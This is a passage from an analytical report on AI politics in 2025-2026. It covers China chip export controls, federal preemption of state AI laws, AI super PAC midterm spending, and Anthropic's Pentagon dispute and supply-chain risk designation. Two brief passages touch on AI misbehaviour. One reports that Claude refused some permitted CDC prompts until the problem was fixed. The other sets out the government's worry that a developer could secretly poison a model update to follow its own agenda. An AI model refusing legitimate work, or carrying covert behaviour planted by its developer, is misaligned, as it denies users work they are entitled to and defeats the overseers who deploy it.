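Sacks and Nvidia argued that the United States should sell China chips somewhat below the best available, so that Chinese developers would remain tied to an American supplier. Programmers who build AI on Nvidia's chips use its software tools, and moving their work to another company's chips is slow and expensive. If Washington cut them off, Chinese developers would have to make Huawei's chips work, and Huawei would gain customers, money and experience that it could use to compete abroad. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

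Opponents of a ban also argue that Nvidia would immediately lose revenue that could pay for research, and the government would lose leverage in trade talks. They see an American company that dominates the world's AI hardware as a national security asset in itself.

Chhabra replied that China's leaders would never accept such dependence. He said their policy was to make China independent of foreign suppliers while making other countries dependent on China, so Beijing would buy American chips only until it could replace them. He also used the history of 5G to dispute Microsoft's argument, saying that Western technology had filled the gaps in China's industry until Chinese companies were strong enough to push Western ones aside. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence, which supports Chhabra's view of Beijing's aims.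 The later sales show that Chinese companies still bought American chips when they could.

### Anthropic's case for withholding chips

Anthropic says computing power is the main American advantage because China already has plenty of electricity, data and talented researchers. The think tank CNAS (2025) likewise called computing power America's "most defensible advantage".

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seemed to undermine this argument in early 2025 by producing a strong model cheaply. Amodei answered at the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability was falling about fourfold a year for everyone. If one developer can spend $10 million on a model and another $1 billion, a fourfold improvement lets them build what would previously have cost $40 million and $4 billion. Both models are better, but the richer developer still has a hundredfold advantage.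 Amodei concluded that efficiency makes chip controls more important, because each chip now yields more capability.

Anthropic adds that the advantage compounds, because a developer with more chips can test more ideas and find more efficiency gains, and AI systems increasingly help with that research. The company also argues that close competition would make AI less safe. If Chinese developers are only just behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments may be afraid to regulate them.

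The company applied a similar policy to its own customers. It already refused to serve China, and in September 2025 it also banned companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in China or other restricted regions. A Chinese group could no longer use Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore, for example. Chhabra said no other frontier developer had gone that far. Amodei later estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. A loss of $300 million would be about 4% of the annual sales rate he reported that October.

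Anthropic loses sales by refusing Chinese-owned customers, but the ban also makes Claude somewhat harder to copy. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### What China's computing gap implies

Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that production was probably around a hundred times greater. The production figure, some of the best evidence against the administration's sales policy, he took from testimony by two administration officials, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security.

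A later estimate in Anthropic's paper, based on the product plans of the two leading companies, puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic, which advocates for export controls, chose these forecasts, and they leave out other Chinese chipmakers as well as Google and Amazon, which make their own AI chips. But the forecasts would have to be wrong by a very large factor for Huawei to be close to Nvidia.

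If they are roughly right, Huawei's main problem is making enough chips, not finding customers. American sales would then mostly add to China's computing power instead of taking business from Huawei. Nvidia could match Huawei's entire 2026 output by sending China 4% of its own. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose 103% from $57 billion a year earlier, so the $2.4 billion from China was about 2% of the total. On the crude assumption that computing power roughly follows revenue, those sales provided about half as much computing power as Huawei's production.

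Sacks's argument is stronger over a longer period. Chan testified to a House committee that China was trying to localize nearly every part of its chip supply chain under the controls, while its AI labs learned to get more from limited computing power. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main chip programs before the controls began. That timing shows China already wanted to be self-sufficient in chips, but it doesn't show how much the controls have sped up its efforts.

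The same figures are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument that computing power largely decides who leads, because China has produced competitive models with so little of it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Anthropic attributes such results to Chinese talent, distillation, smuggling and rented foreign chips. The evidence of smuggling includes federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others, who are accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

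The explanation is plausible, but it makes Anthropic's position hard to disprove, because Anthropic can say the controls are working if Chinese labs fall behind and need tightening if they keep up. Anthropic did make one testable prediction, that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The November rule will only partly test this prediction because it covers only some of those measures.

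### Anthropic's interests and the China argument

Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture fits chip controls better than it fits SB 53, because the controls deny competitors something they need. Chinese models compete with Claude, often at much lower prices, and chips that Nvidia can't sell in China may be easier for American developers to buy. Chinese state media made the accusation directly in September 2026, when People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reported criticism of Amodei's latest proposals.

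The clearest evidence about Anthropic's motive comes from a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, after reports that officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Huang organized a letter against restrictions. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But Amodei opposed such a ban in a statement published by Anthropic, writing that it would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or the Chinese military. A company interested only in protecting its sales would have had good reason to support the ban. Amodei still wanted chip controls and action against distillation, both of which would weaken many of the same competitors.

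Anthropic also took a commercial risk by opposing Nvidia, which had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. In June 2025, Huang had said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called the accusation an outrageous lie. Nvidia stood to gain from open markets at least as plainly as Anthropic did from closed ones, but these interests do not settle how much chip sales would help China.

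In this dispute, Anthropic asked for more federal restrictions on national security grounds, while officials defended trade with the country they had called America's main rival. This makes the company's wider conflict with the administration hard to describe as one between safety and patriotism. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei rejected treating AI as a trade product to "diffuse" around the world and compared its strategic importance to that of nuclear weapons. He also backed two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, to tighten export controls.

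Amodei's position on China can also conflict with his position on safety. He wants every sufficiently capable model in the world to undergo safety testing, which he admits would require Beijing's cooperation. Anthropic says China is more likely to negotiate if the United States has a large lead. But China may also refuse any agreement that would keep it behind, especially with a country withholding the chips it needs to catch up.

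Anthropic's support for strong export powers also carried a risk for the company. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's own models in June 2026.

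## The December 2025 order against state AI laws and the 2026 election spending

On December 11, 2025, three days after clearing Nvidia to sell H200 chips in China, Trump signed an executive order directing federal lawyers and grant officials to oppose state AI laws until Congress passed a national standard. The Senate had declined to suspend such laws in July, and House Republican leaders had considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill but dropped the idea in early December. Anthropic opposed preemption without strong federal rules, and in 2026 it gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

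### What Trump ordered

In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump repeated the complaint about a patchwork of state rules. He also objected that some states force "ideological bias" into AI models and that some regulate beyond their own borders. He wanted Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" and assigned tasks to federal agencies in the meantime.

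The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws at odds with that policy. Its lawyers could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and refer some of them to the task force. The list had to include at least those laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information.

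Trump told Commerce to withhold "non-deployment" funds from states on the list. The funds were part of BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had used in the Senate version of the moratorium. Trump's threat was smaller than Cruz's, which could have cost a state its whole BEAD grant. Trump also asked other agencies whether they could reserve discretionary grants for states that had no conflicting AI law, or that signed a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant lasted.

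The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC's 90-day deadline would start when Commerce published the list. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The theory is that a developer that changes a true answer to comply with state law deceives its customers, so it can't obey both state and federal law.

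The order also required Sacks and Kratsios to draft a proposal for Congress to preempt conflicting state laws. Trump told them to exempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and a state government's own use of AI. The child-safety exemption addressed one of the objections that had defeated the moratorium.

Trump named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination but not SB 53. Two of his instructions still closely fit SB 53, which requires developers to publish and report information. Commerce could have listed it as a suspect disclosure law, and an FCC reporting standard would have overlapped heavily with it.

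### What an executive order can do to a state law

A president can't preempt state law by executive order alone, so SB 53 came into force on schedule three weeks later. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that before a state law loses its effect, Commerce has to refer it to the task force, the Justice Department has to sue, and a court has to issue an injunction. Under the order's wording, however, the task force can also sue over laws that Commerce hasn't listed, though it would still need an injunction.

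The interstate commerce and preemption arguments against SB 53 were weak. Courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California enforce rules on pig housing even though most of the affected farmers were in other states. As for preemption, Congress had passed no law on frontier models for SB 53 to conflict with. The First Amendment argument was probably stronger, because courts sometimes strike down laws that compel companies to publish information.

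Four days after the signing, Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has contested each of the administration's preemption efforts.

The order's threats could still deter states without a court ruling, because a legislature may decide that an AI law isn't worth a federal lawsuit and the loss of grants. Colorado retreated, but the states that were regulating frontier developers weren't deterred. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois adopted a stricter law the following July.

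### Colorado's retreat and the missing list

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline, in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its first known target was the Colorado law that Trump had named. xAI sued Colorado over the law on April 9, and the Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later. The law firm Proskauer said this appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

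The Justice Department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that Colorado was making AI companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". The argument doesn't easily apply to SB 53, which has no rules on discrimination.

No court ruled on the lawsuit. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The administration thus got a weaker law without winning in court, but how much the lawsuit contributed is uncertain, since Proskauer noted that efforts to amend and delay the original act were already under way.

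The rest of the order was carried out slowly. Commerce was due to publish its list by March 11. In April, Axios asked the Justice Department whether the Colorado case was part of that work and got no immediate answer. When Broadband Breakfast reviewed the year's federal preemption efforts at the end of November, it described the order, a White House proposal and a draft FTC statement, but didn't mention a Commerce list. Without a list, Commerce can't withhold broadband money from listed states, and the FCC's deadline doesn't start.

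The FTC missed its deadline by almost four months. On July 1 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly preempts state laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. By then Colorado had already replaced its law.

### The preemption bills in Congress

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on March 20, again asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework had no legal force, so members of Congress had to turn it into a bill or write their own.

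The leading bill was the Great American AI Act, released in draft on June 4, 2026, by Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it combined a three-year limit on state laws with federal requirements on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

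Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state ones. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) linked the change in mood to Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Before that, the White House dealt with the national security risks of AI mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good overall.

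On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws to AI companies, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. In exchange, the federal government would gain emergency power to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) puts the civil penalty at up to $10 million per violation per day, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

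On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Illinois could then keep its audit requirement if it was stricter than the federal version, whereas the July bill would take away the state's power to impose it. Somebody would have to decide which law was more protective, and companies would still face different rules in different states, so supporters of a single standard would lose much of what they want.

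The FRONTIER Act never left committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new House.

### Anthropic's price for preemption

On February 12, 2026, Anthropic announced its first political donation and listed policies it wanted to support, including a robust federal framework and "opposing preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" (Anthropic, 2026). Neither Trump's order nor the White House's March framework met this condition, because neither put any safeguards into law.

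By July Anthropic was arguing that the state transparency laws it had backed were no longer enough, and that governments needed to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine the companies and, as a last resort, slow or block a dangerous model. By that standard, a federal law that preempted state laws would have had to do more than copy SB 53.

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which set out what the company was prepared to accept in return for preemption. Anthropic confirmed the draft and described it as a version of policies it had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) reports that the draft set a computing threshold of 10^25 operations,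 a tenth of SB 53's, and kept the $500 million revenue test.

Anthropic's draft would have preempted SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found its preemption provisions similar to the FRONTIER Act's. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law.

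Whether the draft met Anthropic's February condition depends on what it is compared with. Unlike SB 53, the draft provided for outside evaluation and gave officials a way to stop a release. However, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they judged. Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would not have had to defer to either Commerce or the evaluators.

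The draft also denied Commerce the power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. Anthropic had wanted regulators to be able to update SB 53, but it was now proposing a federal law that only Congress could update and that would stop states from filling the gaps. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organization, said that if many state safety laws were preempted, the federal system replacing them should at least be able to evolve.

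Anthropic had a reason to want judges to check the Commerce Department's power over it, since the department had forced two of its models off the market in June. Hashim read the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from an unpredictable administration that had targeted it. Mowshowitz likewise concluded that Anthropic was more worried about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

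### How the two political networks work

In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that Republican and Democratic strategists run together. Its 501(c)(4) tax status allows it to lobby, educate the public, and work on elections as long as election work isn't its main purpose. It generally doesn't have to name its donors. It also has linked political action committees, including one for each party.

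A super PAC is a committee that can raise unlimited money from people and companies and spend it on advertisements for or against candidates. It can't give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them, and it has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. The model for the AI groups was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. It built up a large fund, spent against candidates who favored rules it disliked and supported friendly ones in both parties. A fund like that can influence even lawmakers in races where it spends nothing, if they believe it might spend against them next time.

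Leading the Future, the larger AI network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

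In July Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million. Anthropic (2026) then said the group couldn't use either donation to influence an election. Its announcement of the February donation hadn't mentioned this restriction, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had described that gift as support for candidates. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First network.

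The restriction matters less than it might seem. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million of other donors' money on public education, Anthropic's gift would free that money for elections. By the end of June, the group had raised more than $80 million, of which $20 million came from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

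### The races and the midterm result

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, where the candidates included Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million attacking Bores by February 19, when Public First's Democratic arm entered the race with $450,000. By the end, Public First had spent about $15 million for Bores and Leading the Future more than $8.1 million against him.

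Bores finished second, even though his side had spent nearly twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters rejected regulation. Leading the Future still defeated a prominent author of state AI law, and other legislators may take that as a warning. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Both networks also lost races in November. The South Carolina figures below come from Stan, and the others come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. White's count for South Carolina is lower, at nearly $4.1 million.

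| Race | Spending by the two networks | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from groups linked to Leading the Future for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in his primary | Marques lost |
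| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in her primary | Buckhout lost |

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. This mattered more to opponents of preemption than any single race, because Trahan's party will control the House when it takes up her proposal for a federal floor. The AI networks deserve little credit or blame for the result, because Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

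Voters were also angry about data centers and rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Anthropic needs data centers as much as OpenAI does, so voters who dislike the whole industry are awkward allies for it. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

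### Political defence or regulatory capture

The order of events supports Anthropic's claim to be defending itself. Leading the Future started six months before Anthropic's first donation and attacked Bores before Public First supported him. If only one side has a large fund, legislators who back AI regulation risk an expensive campaign against them that no one answers, and a second fund lowers that risk. Public First also backed candidates from both parties, including the Republican senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's description of Anthropic as a foe of the administration.

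Anthropic could easily afford to join the election spending. At the rate of sales Amodei reported in October 2025, $40 million was about two days' revenue, but it was 13 times what the company had spent on federal lobbying that year. Anthropic said the policies it was funding were not for its own benefit, because they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". That is true of transparency laws but less clearly true of the limits on chip exports it also listed, because those weaken its Chinese competitors.

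Stigler's theory of capture doesn't depend on who started spending, but it fits Leading the Future's donors at least as well as it fits Anthropic. Spending by both sides shows that both expect regulation to affect their business, but it is weak evidence of which side is right.

Anthropic's draft bill is better evidence, and it counts against Sacks's original accusation that the company was regulating AI through Democratic states. Anthropic was offering to give up those states' frontier laws, and its draft kept SB 53's revenue test. The draft does support a different charge, that a large developer was trading state laws for federal ones it found easier to accept. Anthropic had announced both of its donations on its website, but it had shown the draft only to lawmakers. The safety groups that forced it to promise changes learned the details from a leak.

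## The Pentagon contract dispute and the supply-chain risk designation

On February 27, 2026, fifteen days after Anthropic announced its first political donation, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The immediate cause was a contract dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused any restriction on lawful uses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the supplier's use in government work. Anthropic challenged the designations in two federal courts, which reached opposite results.

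### Claude's military work and its limits

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes few problems between Anthropic and the government before the contract talks. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In August 2025, a month after winning its $200 million Pentagon agreement, Anthropic arranged to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

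Claude Gov has fewer restrictions than the commercial version of Claude, whose safeguards can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. These prohibitions existed only in contracts. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

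Anthropic's limits on surveillance had brought it into conflict with the administration by September 2025, before the Pentagon asked the company to drop them. Its policy restricted surveillance work at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. These agencies work mostly inside the United States, where Anthropic's concern about surveillance of Americans was most relevant.

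Separately, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company, though Lin found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to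 March 4.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. This technical objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". If so, a promise to use Claude only lawfully offers little protection.

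The surveillance argument is closer to what the Pentagon objected to. Congress and the courts normally decide what surveillance the government may conduct, and Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule than they had set. Amodei presented the limits as advice about how Claude behaves, but Anthropic also said that abandoning them would contradict its founding purpose. The Pentagon could reasonably conclude that better test results alone would not settle the disagreement.

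Michael also worried about who would make decisions in an emergency. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could see it as having to ask a supplier's permission during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military operations beyond its usage policy.

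On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for a "hard line" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and discussed the subject with The New York Times on February 12. Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to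 supply what national defence requires.

On February 26, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, saying Anthropic could not do so "in good conscience." He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The president's order and the rival suppliers

Trump acted before the deadline, in a post at 3:47 p.m. on February 27. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and accused it of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He told federal agencies to stop using its technology immediately, but gave those that depended on it, including the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic didn't help with the transition.

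A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to write advertisements. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, an alert to contractors from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), points out that neither post cited any legal authority.

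Agencies with no role in weapons or intelligence began cutting off Claude the same day. The Federal Housing Finance Agency ended its use of Anthropic's products, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. An internal State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours, shortly before the United States went to war with Iran. The deal did not include the limits Anthropic had sought. OpenAI and the department instead described a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to employees. Google, OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to provide models for GenAI.mil, and Hegseth's January order required any new AI contract to include the "any lawful use" clause. The Pentagon therefore had other suppliers willing to accept its terms, which weakens any claim that it had to force Anthropic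 to change its policy.

### Two laws and four restrictions

Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. According to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, it was the first time the U.S. government had publicly named an American company a supply-chain risk under these laws.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that global supply chains left military computer systems open to attack. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or the command of troops. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

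The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers a wider range of information technology, and the heads of other agencies can use it too. It refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and covers manipulation of a product as well as sabotage. An agency normally has to notify a company and let it respond before excluding it, but can act first if there is an urgent national security need. The Pentagon relied on that exception.

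A company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days from receiving notice to challenge the exclusion directly in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The older law doesn't provide for direct appeal, so Anthropic challenged that designation in a federal trial court in San Francisco. It filed both cases on March 9. The San Francisco case also covered the February 27 posts, which affected many more companies and agencies than the designations did.

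| Federal action | What it restricted | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's instruction | Use of Anthropic's technology by every federal agency | Lin ruled that carrying it out was unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Any business between Anthropic and companies that supply the military | Lin ruled it unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute authorized it |
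| Designation under the 2010 law | Anthropic's products in national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2018 act | Anthropic's products in Pentagon contracts and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic requested a rehearing |

### The Pentagon's explanation

On March 2, while still negotiating with Anthropic, Michael wrote a four-page memo giving the government's reasons for the designation under the 2010 law. He argued that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He warned that the department would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

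Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it has no "kill switch" and no visibility into Claude after the military deploys it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In California, the company submitted evidence that a deployed model can't change by itself and that Anthropic can't access it or shut it down. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic would have to provide a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. The government did not dispute this.

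The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic could secretly "poison" a future model update so that it followed the company's moral and policy judgments. This is a more plausible danger, because developers can't fully explain how their models work and tests can't cover every situation a model will encounter. But these limits apply to every AI supplier's models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company.

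Michael gave one other specific reason for distrust. He said that during a military operation, an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier questioning the use of Claude. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude being used.

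### The California ruling

On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the government from enforcing Trump's instruction, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Her central finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

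The government argued that Anthropic's public statements were part of a contract negotiation and therefore weren't protected. Lin disagreed because Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on government use of advanced AI, a matter of public concern. The government did not dispute that its actions would discourage speech.

The best evidence of the motive came from Michael's memo, the Pentagon's own written justification. He wrote that Anthropic had gone from a manageable business problem to an "unacceptable national security threat" during the negotiations. He cited the company's public criticism as one reason, saying it was using the talks for public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

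Lin also relied on the posts by Trump and Hegseth, who had accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. She took this to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite. The posts are weaker evidence than the memo, since both men also complained about the company's terms of service, and "strong-arm" could refer to its refusal to change them.

The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused the contract terms in silence. It noted that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without such a response, and that officials acted only after the company refused to drop its limits. But the government also said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin concluded that, by the government's own account, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation simply by accepting the terms.

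The other problems with the government's actions did not depend on its motive:

- The 2010 law is about covert sabotage, and Anthropic had openly stated what it wanted in a contract.
- Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that the department had considered any.
- Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael, the official negotiating the contract, did it instead.
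- Anthropic had no chance to answer the Pentagon's claims about its technology before the government punished it.

Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also ruled for several agencies that had not taken part or had taken only interim steps.

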